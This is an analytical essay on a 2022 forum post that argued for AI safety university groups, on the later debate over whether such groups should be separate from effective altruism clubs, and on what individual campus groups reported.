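# The 2022 case for AI safety university groups, and whether to separate them from effective altruism groups

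## What the 2022 post argued

An AI safety university group is a student club or programme whose members learn how advanced AI could cause severe harm and prepare for work on preventing it. Most of the early ones were part of clubs for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and to act on the answer. Campus organisers have since disagreed over whether AI safety should have its own clubs. In a forum post of June 2022, an organiser at Georgia Tech argued that many more campuses should have AI safety activities, more or less regardless of which club ran them. People often trace the case for separate clubs to this post, although it did not argue for separation.

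### Effective altruism on campus

Effective altruists compare causes as different as global poverty, animal welfare and AI, and ask where an extra hour or dollar would help most. Their student clubs teach that way of thinking. More than 80 universities had such a club by mid-2022. Most clubs put "Effective Altruism" before the university's name, according to *Types of groups*, a guide from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement. They run career workshops, charity pledge drives and, if they have the capacity, introductory courses. In *CEA's University Group Accelerator Program (UGAP)*, McCurdy (2022) invited small new clubs to apply for stipends, mentors and training from CEA to help them grow.

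Many effective altruists rank AI among their top priorities because the stakes could be very high and few people work on the problem. If systems more capable than people came to pursue aims that nobody intended, humanity might permanently lose control of them or die out, a threat effective altruists call an existential risk. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a profile from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation close to the movement, put the number of people working on the problem at about 300. One reader asked how the number could still be so low when AI had topped the EA agenda for most of a decade. Part of the reply was that the count was strict and excluded people still training for the work and the profile's own author.

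Clubs often recruit through an introductory programme of weekly readings and small-group discussions, which many call a fellowship. The standard one for AI safety in 2022 was AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the whole range of mental work that people do. Richard Ngo, who was working on AI governance at OpenAI in 2022, first compiled the curriculum in January 2021. Each week, for eight weeks or more, participants spend about 2.5 hours on readings and exercises and 1.5 hours in discussion, in groups of four to six with a facilitator who knows the material. The course covers the basics of machine learning, the case that AGI could endanger humanity, and research topics such as reward modelling (training a system on a learned estimate of what people want) and scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check). It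 ends with careers. A background in computer science helps but isn't required.

### From a competition entry to a forum post

On 30 June 2022 mic, an organiser of EA at Georgia Tech, posted *AI safety university groups: a promising opportunity to reduce existential risk* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. A copy appeared on LessWrong, a related forum where much AI safety writing is published. The author's public profile gives no other name, but it shows that mic had taken the online versions of an introductory EA course and AGI Safety Fundamentals.

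The post drew modest attention, with one comment and 53 points from readers' votes on the EA Forum. *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, which announced the launch of a research-minded student group, was posted the same day and received 128 points, according to *Building the field of AI safety*, the forum's index of writing on the subject.

The idea predated the June post by a few months. The Future Fund (2022) held a competition for project ideas, with a deadline of 7 March 2022 and a prize of $5,000 for each idea it liked enough to add to its website. The fund made grants to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and its parent foundation got most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. One entry proposed paying for AI safety groups at leading computer science universities. It is almost certainly mic's, because the writer calls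 EA at Georgia Tech "my group" and uses examples that reappear in the June post. The writer also thanks "Kaivu from MIT" for the original idea. MIT already had an unofficial AI safety club, with a talk series and a reading group on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network.

The entry was a request for money. Students would build up AI safety on their campus alongside their degree or during a semester off, or the fund would sponsor someone from outside to help. The role was modelled on CEA's "campus specialist", a paid organiser for EA clubs, but focused on AI safety. The entry also suggested a large team of organisers, paid places at training bootcamps and stipends for research. It described the outside helper as supporting an EA group at a leading university, and did not propose separating AI safety organising from EA.

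The entry did not win a prize or an honourable mention. In *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*, Beckstead (2022) reported close to 1,000 submissions and named six winners and fifteen honourable mentions, one of them a plan to build EA communities at universities in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Only about one entry in fifty was recognised, so losing is poor evidence against the idea. By June, mic had dropped the request for money and was writing for students who might start something themselves.

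### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts with the dangers of AI. AI systems trained to maximise an objective often do so in ways nobody wanted. One of mic's examples was YouTube's recommendation system, which learned to hold viewers' attention and steered them towards more extreme videos. Another was GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, which could leak personal information from its training data. Such failures would be more serious in more capable systems, and methods that keep a simple model safe might fail on an advanced one. Companies such as Google Brain and Meta AI were building more general systems and, in mic's view, investing little in safety.

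According to the post, the field needed researchers in machine learning and policy, but also software engineers, security specialists, social scientists, and people to handle operations and communications. In a footnote, mic added that research impact is very uneven, with the most influential machine learning researchers ahead by a factor of about 1,000 in highly influential citations, and that organisers should therefore prioritise students who seem likely to become exceptional. If that is right, attendance is a weak measure of a group's worth, since one outstanding recruit could matter more than many others.

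Universities have many such people who are still choosing a career. According to mic, most students had never heard of AI safety, including most of those interested in AI. The post cites no survey for this, but the claim was plausible five months before ChatGPT was released.

A reading group was an easy remedy to start. The curriculum and a guide for facilitators already existed, and organisers needed only ten or more hours of engagement with the subject, some care in explaining it, and the ability to run a project reliably. About 50 EA clubs had started with an introductory EA course, and mic expected an AI safety course to get groups started in the same way. The work grows as more students join. Georgia Tech's course had 33 students that spring, enough for six to eight discussion groups, which means nine to twelve hours of discussion to lead each week. EA NYU, with more than 40 applications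 for a similar course, had to recruit facilitators who joined by video.

The premise most relevant to separation is that an AI safety course draws students whom general EA outreach misses. As evidence, mic cited the course at Georgia Tech, where about 30 of the 33 participants had no earlier contact with the EA club. This is suggestive, but the club had opened only the previous August, six months before the course began in February, so most of the campus had presumably never dealt with it. The figure therefore doesn't show that the club would have failed to reach these students later.

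mic knew of only 16 groups with significant AI safety activities, compared with 80 or more EA clubs worldwide. Only a handful of the 16 covered AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Even EA at Harvard, a large and successful club, wanted another full-time organiser for AI safety. (In July 2026, *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* still included an appeal for students to start groups at strong universities without one.) The case therefore rested on a large need, an accessible supply of people, a low-cost way to reach them and little competition.

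The weakest part of the argument is probably the link between finishing a reading group and working in the field. After one semester, mic's only evidence for that link was participants' stated plans.

### What a group would do, and who should not start one

In mic's plan, a club first gets students interested in working on AI safety, then helps them acquire the skills to do so. To interest students, mic recommended running AGI Safety Fundamentals locally, and said that talks, retreats, screenings of Robert Miles's YouTube videos on AI safety, and one-to-one conversations had also worked.

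The second goal takes longer. Members would take courses in deep learning, find research work with a professor, and apply for summer programmes and internships, including ordinary software jobs that build experience. A more established club could replicate a well-known machine learning paper or run its own experiment, and mic linked to the Harvard announcement at this point. Students often don't do what they know they should do next, so mic also saw a use for modest support like that planned by Stanford's AI safety group, with shared working sessions and peers who hold each other to their goals.

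A much smaller option for someone with almost no free time was to advertise AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course that EA Cambridge, the club at the University of Cambridge, ran online for students anywhere. An organiser could promote it to a computer science department through a mailing list, a professor or a student chat group, which mic guessed might take a couple of hours. The earlier competition entry was more careful. Its writer thought advertising might capture most of the value of a local course, but was unsure whether EA Cambridge's application process suited people completely new to the subject. The June post doesn't mention this doubt, though it does suggest lunches so that online participants on the same campus can meet.

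Although the post is meant to recruit organisers, it also lists reasons not to organise a group. Some people would be much more excited to build up general EA or animal welfare groups. Some campuses have few students interested in AI, and an organiser there may have no time to help a group elsewhere. Others would have to give up key chances to gain technical experience. Some would do more good by working on AI safety directly than by recruiting students less suited to it. This last reason is fairly persuasive, because the qualities mic wanted in an organiser, knowledge of the subject and sound judgement in talking about it, are also useful in the field itself.

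mic named two dangers. A clumsy organiser can make AI safety sound absurd or off-putting, and students may keep that first impression for years. A group can also make AGI itself look exciting. Students who hear about its economic promise but not its hazards might then help build it, adding to the problem the group exists to reduce. To guard against both dangers, mic advised starting small, asking someone for feedback before emailing a whole university, and keeping in regular contact with other AI safety or EA organisers. These habits are sensible, but they wouldn't tell an organiser whether the group had led students to build AGI, since that would show only in the jobs members take years later.

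### The footnote on separate clubs

The post's first footnote defines "AI safety university groups" to include EA clubs with significant activities aimed at building the AI safety community. Readers could understandably remember the post as a call for stand-alone clubs, because the opening summary contrasts the groups named in the title with "cause-neutral effective altruism community building". The contrast is between two kinds of outreach, and a single club can do both, as mic's did.

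The post discusses separation only in the same footnote. There, mic argues that a club with "AI safety" in its name can help with marketing, because "effective altruism" sounds unrelated to computers to an average computer science student, but adds, "I don't think it matters that much overall."

The post's list of active groups also suggests this. It has 17 entries, although the text says 16, and 13 of them carry only an EA name, such as EA Warwick, Columbia EA or EA Georgetown. MIT is listed under two names, as "EA at MIT / AI Safety at MIT". The other three are the OxAI Safety Hub at Oxford, AI Safety at Mila (a research institute in Montreal) and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, whose name covers more than AI. The names don't show who runs or pays for each club, so the list can't settle how many of these groups were independent. It does show that mic usually pictured an AI safety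 university group as an EA club with a reading group in it.

The practical advice rests on the same assumption. Organisers could apply to CEA for money for snacks and books, ask EA Cambridge for help finding facilitators, and send keen participants to EA conferences and to 80,000 Hours for career advice. Thirteen days earlier, in June, mic had published a companion piece, *Starting an EA uni group is simple and effective, thanks to intro EA programs*, which urged students to found more EA groups. Mic is therefore unlikely to have wanted AI safety removed from them.

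### Three degrees of separation

Separating AI safety from an EA club can mean several things, and a campus can do one without the others.

The mildest form is separate activities, where an EA club keeps its name and leaders but runs an AI safety course alongside its general one. EA at Georgia Tech worked this way in spring 2022, and students could take the AI course without first taking an introduction to effective altruism.

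A separate name goes a step further, since posters and emails then mention AI safety but not effective altruism. The same people may still run both groups. The paired MIT entry looks like an example, and this is the only degree of separation discussed in the footnote.

Separate leadership and money change who decides what the group does. The effective altruism group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison runs a general EA course and refers students to other student organisations for AI safety, which it describes as independent and as sharing many of its values. At Oxford, the safety and governance team of OxAI became a separate organisation, the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI), in summer 2024, according to OAISI's *About Us* page. It separated from a student society for AI in general, rather than from an EA group.

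A separate group is one with its own name and leaders, even if it shares members or funders with an EA club. For example, a club can elect its own officers and answer to nobody in the EA club, yet still be funded by a grant from an EA funder.

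## The arguments for and against separate groups

Almost nobody answered the June 2022 post directly. On LessWrong, mic's copy received 14 points and no comments. The same author's short post in March about asking AI companies what they were doing for safety had received 51 points on the site. Interest in the subject grew later. A June 2023 essay that favoured AI safety groups over EA groups received 80 points and 16 comments, according to *University groups*, the EA Forum's index of posts about student clubs. Most of the arguments over separation are in essays like that one and the replies to them.

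### Stanford's plan for a new group

In spring 2022 the organisers of Stanford's EA club decided to move most of their AI activities into a new group, Stanford AI Alignment, for reasons given in *The Tree of Life* (Mukobi, 2022). Over the previous year the club had invited more AI speakers to its Monday dinners, organised retreats and run AGI Safety Fundamentals. Emails advertising an AI speaker brought in many students the organisers had never met. Some were interested in AI safety and had heard of the introductory EA course but had decided not to apply. Meanwhile, some existing members felt at times that the club was only about AI and had no room for other causes.

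Mukobi assumed that AI safety work does not require an EA outlook, and that EA would put off many students who could do the work well. The first assumption is plausible, since someone can study how a neural network works without any view on how to compare charities. Stanford has better evidence for the second than Georgia Tech, because some students at the dinners knew about the EA course and turned it down, though Mukobi didn't say how many. Organisers could test it by advertising the same course to similar students under an EA name and an AI safety name, then comparing who applied and who finished. A clear preference for the AI safety name would not by itself show that a separate group is needed, because an EA club can use that name for one of its own courses.

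A separate name would do less to fix the complaint that the EA club had become all about AI. If the same few people ran both groups and cared mainly about AI, the EA club could still neglect global health and animal welfare. It would need some leaders who wanted to spend their time on those causes. Mukobi also hoped to place the new group under one of two Stanford research centres so that it would benefit from the centre's reputation among academics. This would probably be easier for a group with its own officers.

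Even so, the new group would have relied on the EA club to send it interested students from the introductory course, and perhaps to share some of the organising. Mukobi estimated that an organiser working ten hours a week could support 16 students in reading groups and five more advanced members. Mukobi thought newer communities probably shouldn't copy the plan unless they had an established EA group or at least four part-time organisers. The plan is therefore weak support for starting a separate group on a campus with no EA club.

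Mukobi credited organisers at Georgia Tech and Harvard with much of the thinking, so people at mic's own club helped inspire a separate group. The Harvard team had also started alongside existing EA outreach, according to its founders' post *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*. In June 2023, Mukobi added a note that Stanford's first year had been quite successful but had strayed far from parts of the plan.

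### A case against clubs of any kind

Early in 2022, an EA Forum contributor argued against using student clubs to serve AI safety at all. Many university organisers were thinking of switching their EA clubs to AI safety, but the contributor thought it would be hard to sustain a community around a cause in which fewer than 1% of members will find jobs. Recent hiring rounds at Anthropic, an AI company, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, had attracted about 100 applicants for each place. The contributor argued that organisers should leave their groups and do work designed specifically to get people into AI safety jobs. The contributor also argued that EA Cambridge's online course and workshops shared between universities could do most of what a club would do and take much less of organisers' time.

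An organiser of EA at Georgia Tech, very probably mic, replied that the job advertisements had attracted many unqualified people because they listed few firm requirements. The organiser thought it was better to ask how much harder it is to get a job in AI safety than elsewhere in AI. Good AI jobs are scarce too, the organiser argued, yet many universities have popular AI clubs that presumably help members towards such careers. The organiser did not want an EA club to go "all-in on AI safety", and said Georgia Tech was considering a separate AI safety club before the next school year. If the organiser was mic, mic had been considering a split only months before writing that the choice of club didn't matter much.

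The reply is right about the hiring figures. They count applications, and one person can apply to many places, so they don't show a club member's chance of ever working in the field. The contributor also said that most applicants were underqualified, which is a reason to train students, and training was half of what mic wanted clubs to do. But the reply's comparison with AI clubs is flawed, because a student who fails to get a top AI job can take a lesser one without causing harm, whereas a member of an AI safety group who can't find safety work may end up doing capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful.

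The job market has also changed a lot since then. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, wrote in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that by October 2025 new safety researchers at some employers could earn around $1 million a year, including shares. Training programmes were also growing quickly. High pay for a few people doesn't show that the average club member can get a job, but it makes a fixed figure of 1% hard to defend.

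Some later advice to AI safety groups is close to what the contributor wanted. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* recommends that organisers who expect advanced AI soon concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. It favours selective training and small gatherings of people who already know the subject. A student group can do this without disbanding, so organisers had less need to choose between running a club and recruiting than it seemed in 2022.

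### The comparison a year later

Kuhan Jeyapragasan ran Stanford's EA club and later helped set up MIT's AI safety group. In *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), where CB stands for community building, he concluded that people who could do either kind of organising well would generally do more good in AI safety. He assumed that reducing AI risk is probably the most effective way to do good, so readers who doubt this have less reason to agree.

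His main evidence was that AI safety programmes at MIT attracted about five times as many applications as EA programmes after similar amounts of outreach. He also found graduate students and professors more willing to engage with AI safety groups than with EA groups. He added that organisers of AI safety groups had to learn the subject and could more easily move into research later. A commenter from Carnegie Mellon also reported strong interest in AI safety there, and said that few people attended both AI safety and EA events. This suggests that EA events probably would not have reached most of the AI safety students. Those students might still have taken an AI course run by the EA club, as students at Georgia Tech had.

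Some of his other reasons concerned the reputation of EA, which had suffered from several scandals, including the collapse of FTX in November 2022. He admitted that the effect on students at top universities seemed much smaller than he had expected. In a survey he cited by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, only 20% of people who had heard of EA had heard of FTX. He also thought that paying organisers and hiring large venues looks odder for a charitable cause than for a group about AI. These reasons support a different name but don't require different leaders, and the name would do little to protect the AI safety group's reputation if a student newspaper found the same people and money behind both groups.

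Applications measure only initial interest. Jeyapragasan acknowledged that many of the people he expected to have the most impact had come to EA first and turned to AI later, and that strong ethical commitments might matter more than he thought for lasting career changes. One commenter similarly said that EA's members often devote much of their lives to it and stay for a long time. To compare the two kinds of group properly, someone would have to follow members of both for several years and count how many were still working on AI safety.

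Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, gave more of the reasons against separate groups in a companion piece, *Where on the continuum of pure EA to pure AIS should you be?* (2023; AIS stands for AI safety). She described herself as fairly confused about the choice and suggested that organisers consider personal fit, track record, keeping options open, and risks.

She pointed out that a great EA organiser may be a mediocre AI safety organiser, since the second job calls for more technical knowledge and more credibility with professors. EA groups also produce people who work on AI safety, so an excellent EA group might produce more of them than a mediocre AI safety group. This argument is persuasive for an organiser choosing between the two. But if a campus has one person suited to each job, it favours two groups with separate leaders.

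McCurdy noted that the successful AI safety groups were only about a year old. They were also at top universities, with plenty of money and unusually talented and committed organisers, so other campuses might not be able to repeat their results. This doubt was fair in 2023, and only results from more years and more campuses could resolve it. She also recalled that EA groups had crowded out almost all the student groups for 80,000 Hours and for Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. AI safety groups could do the same to EA groups.

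She argued for keeping options open because another problem may turn out to matter more than AI, and people who have learned to compare causes could then switch to it. She conceded that many successful movements have focused on a single problem. Campus data cannot settle whether to keep options open, because that depends mostly on how confident one is that AI matters most. The argument also supports an EA group only if the group discusses other causes, since one that talks only about AI keeps few options open.

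### Two of McCurdy's risks

McCurdy thought that AI safety groups might do more harm than EA groups by annoying professors and damaging the field's credibility. She also thought that habits of careful reasoning were less naturally part of AI safety groups than of EA groups, where the curriculum at least teaches them. Jeyapragasan reported much the same from his own experience. These were impressions from two well-placed organisers, neither of whom had systematically compared members' reasoning. If they were right, an AI safety group could respond by changing its curriculum, without putting itself under an EA club.

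Her other main worry was that the groups would produce capabilities researchers. Her partial answer was that AI companies already had no trouble hiring such people, so one more would make little difference unless that person was particularly brilliant. This exception weakens her answer, because mic had advised organisers to look for students likely to become exceptional. Mukobi had been more optimistic. He thought a group would be worthwhile even if it produced as many capabilities researchers as safety researchers, because far more people already worked on capabilities and most of that work would not bring AGI any sooner.

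In the comments under Jeyapragasan's essay, one person guessed that the groups produced about one capabilities researcher for every 20 safety researchers, but said they didn't trust the figure. Another expected the share going into capabilities to be higher. Others knew people who had come through AI safety outreach, hadn't found a safety job or hadn't wanted one, and had gone to work on capabilities. Jeyapragasan acknowledged that past writing and outreach on AI safety might have sped up capabilities more than they had helped safety. Records of where members worked a few years later would resolve much of this uncertainty.

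The same reading group run by an EA club would carry much the same risk, so the worry counts against separation only if an EA club's emphasis on altruism filters out people who would later take capabilities jobs. Mukobi seems to have thought some filter was needed, since the Stanford plan was to select for altruism and responsibility even without the EA label. Nobody in this exchange had evidence on whether an EA club filters people better.

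In an appendix, McCurdy wrote that within a year or two she would like the 5 to 15 best universities for AI to have both well-run AI safety groups with paid staff and EA groups devoted to comparing causes. She called this an extremely rough guess. Although she had set out to give the case against separate groups, she too wanted them at the universities where they were most likely to work.

*Why EA community building*, from CEA's groups team, also recommends having both kinds of group. Its author agrees that talking to people about AI safety is the simplest way to get them working on it, but thinks that the question of how to do the most good attracts a different set of talented people. If all the best organisers chose one kind, the other might disappear. As evidence that EA groups work, the author cites a 2020 survey of effective altruists and longtermists (people who give great weight to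 the long-run future), in which 42% of respondents mentioned local groups. Those respondents were already involved, so the figure can't show how many students the groups had failed to attract.

The same author thought AI safety would go better if effective altruists were a large minority of the people working on it. When most people share an identity, they may trust each other too readily and dismiss ideas from outside. This is one of the better arguments for separate leadership, because an AI safety group run entirely by an EA club's officers would do little to bring in people who think differently.

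### The complaint from Columbia

In August 2023 a student who had recently resigned as president of Columbia's EA club published *University EA Groups Need Fixing*. Every highly engaged effective altruist the student knew had decided that AI safety was the most pressing problem, whatever their background, except people already committed to animal welfare and some with strong training in biology. The student thought few of them had seriously compared causes. Members gained status by agreeing about AI, and at retreats they heard confident arguments for days with no time to check them. At the end of one introductory course, two of the five participants in a discussion group chose AI safety, though neither had studied AI. The student, who facilitated the group, pushed those two towards conferences and advanced courses and did not follow up with the other three.

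Some readers found this evidence thin. Two out of five is not many, and people can reasonably decide that climate change matters most without a degree in climate science. The former president also admitted they had probably overestimated how much facilitators influence participants. But another organiser described an almost identical experience at a different club, where members who prioritised AI seemed to have an advantage in getting recognition and funding.

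MacAskill replied that AI safety was now big enough to have its own movement, separate from EA. Global health and farm animal welfare already had movements outside EA, while AI safety overlapped with EA much more. He feared that otherwise AI safety would end up "eating EA". He also suggested that local groups drift toward AI safety because an organiser can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought hard and reached their own conclusions.

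A new name won't help much if EA clubs drift towards AI because their leaders and funders judge them by the number of AI safety researchers they produce. Leaders would need another measure of success, and the easiest way to get one may be to let a separate group recruit for AI safety. Surveys before and after a course, asking members which causes they favour and why, could show whether they were weighing the causes or adopting their facilitator's view.

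One commenter thought it would be wrong to push out people who had come to AI safety through EA principles, and that EA should be proud of having noticed the problem early. Another feared that separate conferences and clubs would make each side less intellectually diverse. A third wondered whether AI safety needed to be a movement at all, since most global health work isn't one. McCurdy found many of MacAskill's points compelling. She added that her team's most common reason for turning down a group was that its organisers agreed with EA ideas without understanding the arguments for and against them.

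Separation could also move the problem to the AI safety group rather than solve it. Everyone who joins an AI safety group has, in a sense, already chosen the cause, so the group has less reason to question it. Later that August, mic published a post on how AI safety outreach could encourage better reasoning, and linked to the Columbia essay.

### Later views on keeping both

In September 2023 a commenter on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* expected AI safety to form its own ecosystem, so that people could work in it without taking part in EA, as they already could in global development. Two years later, AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups on campus, much as McCurdy had feared. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill called this shift "probably an error, at least in extent", while saying that he didn't know the details of local groups. He quoted Claire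 Zabel, a grantmaker at the EA funder Open Philanthropy, who had advised recruiters in June 2022, the same month as mic's post, to talk more about existential risk and less about effective altruism. MacAskill thought this might have been good advice at the time, but that the shift had since gone too far.

MacAskill's main reason was timing. A typical member is about 20 and needs roughly three years to start contributing to AI safety, so students recruited in 2025 would begin in 2028 at the earliest. If AGI arrived early, they would be too late to help much to make it safe. They could still help with problems that last longer, such as the use of AI to seize power or the moral status of AI systems, which he thought suited people with an EA outlook. This argument depends on forecasts about AI, and it has more to do with what a group teaches than with whether it is an EA or AI safety group. MacAskill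 accepted the second point, since he wanted AI safety groups to cover these subjects too.

The best counterargument he had heard, which he considered strong, was that interest in AI safety was growing fast and a campus with only an EA group would fail to benefit from it. His best guess was that universities should have both kinds of group where possible, and that the groups should share many events. This is compatible with his 2023 position that AI safety should have its own movement, partly so that EA could survive. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, a staff member at 80,000 Hours, which had by then made AI its focus, likewise wanted the organisation to keep teaching EA ideas and encouraging people to join the community.

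In 2026, one effective altruist who worked on causes other than AI safety wrote that people like them gained less from the community, professionally and socially, than they had in 2022. Stanford's members had said something similar before the split there. The 2026 complaint suggests that separate AI safety groups on campus had not restored variety to the wider movement.

AI safety groups and EA groups still sometimes grow out of each other. The University of British Columbia's AI safety group found some of its leadership team through the campus EA club, according to *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*. At the University of Pennsylvania, a first-year engineering student named Hazem appealed for organisers in *Help revive EA at UPenn* because the EA club had been inactive since spring 2024. In August 2026 Hazem posted *Help re start AI safety at UPenn*, and thanked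 people met at EA conferences for saying that the university should also have an AI safety group.

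## What individual campus groups reported

In the 2022 post, mic cited results from three campuses to support the call for more groups. Organisers elsewhere have since published fuller accounts, mostly to help other organisers, and several of these accounts openly describe what went wrong.

### Courses in spring 2022

By June 2022, about 15 of the 33 students on Georgia Tech's course planned to work in AI safety. mic didn't report how many had the same plan in February. Some students already knew about the subject from effective altruism, LessWrong or YouTube, and mic thought this had helped to fill the course. A few of the 15 may therefore have decided before it began. Others probably came for the cutting-edge deep learning research that the club advertised, or for the free copy of *Human Compatible*, a book on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which the club gave to anyone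 who filled in a one-minute form.

An EA club ran this course, so the result is better evidence for running such courses than for starting a separate AI safety group. Georgia Tech had no separate group for comparison.

The EA club at Imperial College London ran a weekly reading group on AI safety papers for 10 to 20 people, mostly master's and doctoral students in computing. Eleven members went on a research retreat to write entries for a contest on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows. A doctoral student who directed the group lectured on long-term AI risk in Imperial's AI ethics module.

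At Oxford, about 70 people came to the AI Safety Hub's first talk, and about 60 joined its version of AGI Safety Fundamentals. The Hub was the only one of the three groups named for AI safety, and it drew the largest numbers. But it also had help from full-time staff who had already graduated, and local researchers had agreed to supervise summer projects, so the name may have had little to do with the turnout.

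### Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022

The Harvard AI Safety Team began in spring 2022 with about 15 members, nearly all of them seriously considering a career in the field. It followed a full semester of outreach at Harvard about existential risk, with free books, reading groups and weekly dinners. In *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, the founder credited much of the group's success to this outreach. The separate group's first members therefore came largely from people whom broader outreach had already reached.

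That autumn, the Harvard team and a new sister group, MIT AI Alignment, ran a joint introductory course. Over 230 people applied, about 130 enrolled in 13 discussion groups, and about 60 were still attending in early December, according to *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), by the Harvard team's founder, Xander Davies, and seven others.

The organisers presented AI safety mainly as an interesting technical problem that also happened to be important. They advertised in advanced computer science and mathematics classes and asked well-connected students to message their friends. They recommended this approach to other groups, though they hadn't compared it with a more altruistic pitch to similar students.

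Below the LessWrong copy of *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, one of the organisers wrote that many people in the research programme were excited about AI but didn't care much about safety. The organiser suggested starting a course with several weeks on safety, so that people with no interest in it would leave before the technical material. Yet participants in the introductory course had liked the technical material best, especially recent work on interpretability. It came in weeks seven and eight, after many had left, and the organisers wanted to move it earlier. That might keep more students, but it would also keep more of those who had come only for the machine learning.

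Few campuses could have matched the resources behind these numbers. More than a dozen organisers each gave over ten hours a week, and several worked nearly full time. All but one of the facilitators had done research on the topic they taught. The Harvard team had an office, and participants did the reading during meetings instead of beforehand. Open Philanthropy recommended a $151,678 grant to lease office space for the team. In October 2024 it recommended another $1.17 million for both groups' running costs, according to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*.

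Participants dropped out at a much higher rate at MIT than at Harvard. The organisers gave no separate figures, but suspected several causes: the lack of an office, a later start, fewer friends taking the course together, and an MIT-specific dislike of reading groups. They had also neglected meetings for students who already knew the subject. A commenter pointed out that the discussion groups averaged ten people, about twice the size that AGI Safety Fundamentals recommended. The two campuses differed in so many ways that any of these explanations could be right. In two smaller courses on AI governance, 14 of 15 participants stayed, though the same commenter guessed that they were already interested in governance.

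MIT's group recovered, and by 2026 MIT AI Alignment counted more than 300 active members and 43 papers by members and alumni. The Harvard Crimson reported that the Harvard team had grown to 35 students from both universities by March 2023, with about 50 more in its course. In 2024, under its later name, AISST, the team listed more than 24 papers and governance works that members had released since June of that year. Papers are firmer evidence than career plans, but the members had spent the summer in San Francisco, London and other cities, so other institutions presumably deserve part of the credit.

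### Four new clubs at Wisconsin–Madison

In 2022–23 the EA club at the University of Wisconsin–Madison set up four clubs. Three were for AI safety, biosecurity and animal advocacy, and the fourth ran short research projects on existential risks. Each registered with the university as an independent organisation, but their leaders all came from the EA club, and its outreach team advertised all four.

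Each registered club got its own table at the student organisations fair and one email to every student at the university. These two channels had previously brought in half the applications to the EA club's course. On a campus with similar rules, the extra table and email are a good reason to register a separate group, even if students don't object to the EA name.

The AI safety club's course had 21 applicants, and about 14 people finished it. Five of them joined the organising team, and the EA club estimated that four participants had made clear plans to work in the field. Nobody except the organisers had yet contributed to AI safety research or found a job in it.

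Across the new clubs, 9 of 61 applicants made clear plans for careers that the organisers considered high-impact, compared with 5 of 57 applicants to the EA club's general course. The organisers rightly called this weak evidence for cause-specific clubs, since a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

Separation also caused problems. Many members didn't know how their club was related to the EA club, or that the other new clubs existed. Hardly anyone made friends across clubs, and members rarely discussed EA principles. The organisers worried that future leaders would drop those principles, so they planned to require leaders to be committed effective altruists. This would protect the clubs' original purpose but limit who could run them.

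### A campus with less support

*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes the group that Lucy and Josh founded at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in 2024. UBC had no major AI safety organisation nearby and few professors interested in the subject, and the founders hoped to get one to three students excited. But 58 people applied for the first introductory course, and the founders accepted 32. About 50 people took part in the group's programmes that year. The group had some advantages, including a university with more than 60,000 students and a grant from Open Philanthropy, most of which it spent on food. The founders thought the free meals might explain why attendance held up well, since few UBC clubs offered them.

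Unusually, they also surveyed participants at both the first and last sessions. Participants anonymously rated, on a five-point scale, how much they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average rose from 3.41 among 22 people to 3.69 among 16, while the median stayed at 3.5. The small rise in the average may not reflect any change of mind. If the six people missing from the second survey had averaged about 2.7 in the first, their absence alone would account for it.

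Josh had started the group partly because he thought many students would change their plans once they heard strong arguments about AI risk. He took the survey as evidence against this. He also struggled to get interested students to work on projects. Nobody completed an optional project during reading break, and only two people came to a one-day project event just before final exams.

About seven former participants were working in AI safety by the time the founders wrote. Josh guessed that the group had influenced at least some of them, but it is hard to know how much. One of the group's most successful recruits already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience when Lucy met him at a dance class. He later got places on MATS, a mentored research programme, and on Anthropic's fellowship.

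The founders also regretted defining AI safety so broadly at first. They had welcomed people concerned about bias and deepfakes as well as people focused on extinction, and the second group was consistently outnumbered. An AI safety name can attract people whom an EA name would miss, but they may not come for the problem the organisers want to work on.

### Georgia Tech's separate group

Georgia Tech now has a separate group, the AI Safety Initiative (AISI), which Gaurav Sett founded in 2022, according to a university news item. It very probably grew out of the EA club's programme. In a forum profile from around 2022, an organiser named Roland described taking the EA club's alignment seminar and then helping to run the club's "AI Safety sub-organization". Many other AI safety groups started inside EA groups and later became more independent, according to *AI Safety University Organizing*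 (2024), a guide based on the views of organisers at 13 groups. If AISI started the same way, its later results can't show that the organisers should have started with a separate group.

In 2024–25 AISI received over 160 applications for its introductory course and ran 16 discussion groups of six to eight students, or roughly 100 to 130 people. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* (Yixiong and Parv, 2025) estimates that fewer than 20% of them became engaged members, which is about 25 people at most. More than 90% of the organisers and engaged members had taken the course, but this would be expected in any club that sends most newcomers to its course.

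The following year went much better. In *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, Khire, yix and colleagues reported that more than 15 members won paid fellowships or full-time jobs, though they called this an outlier. AISI received 359 applications for its technical and policy courses over two terms and accepted about 169. About 50% of participants finished the technical course and 85% finished the policy course. The organisers had come to prefer starting technical groups with 10 to 12 people because they expected many to leave.

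They attributed much of their success to spending time on a few promising people. One of these people, Parv, became an organiser soon after a dinner with Yixiong, completed a fellowship, and is now chief of staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But almost everyone who had won a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in the field, had shown an interest in AI safety early on. AISI may therefore have been better at finding and helping such people than at changing people's minds.

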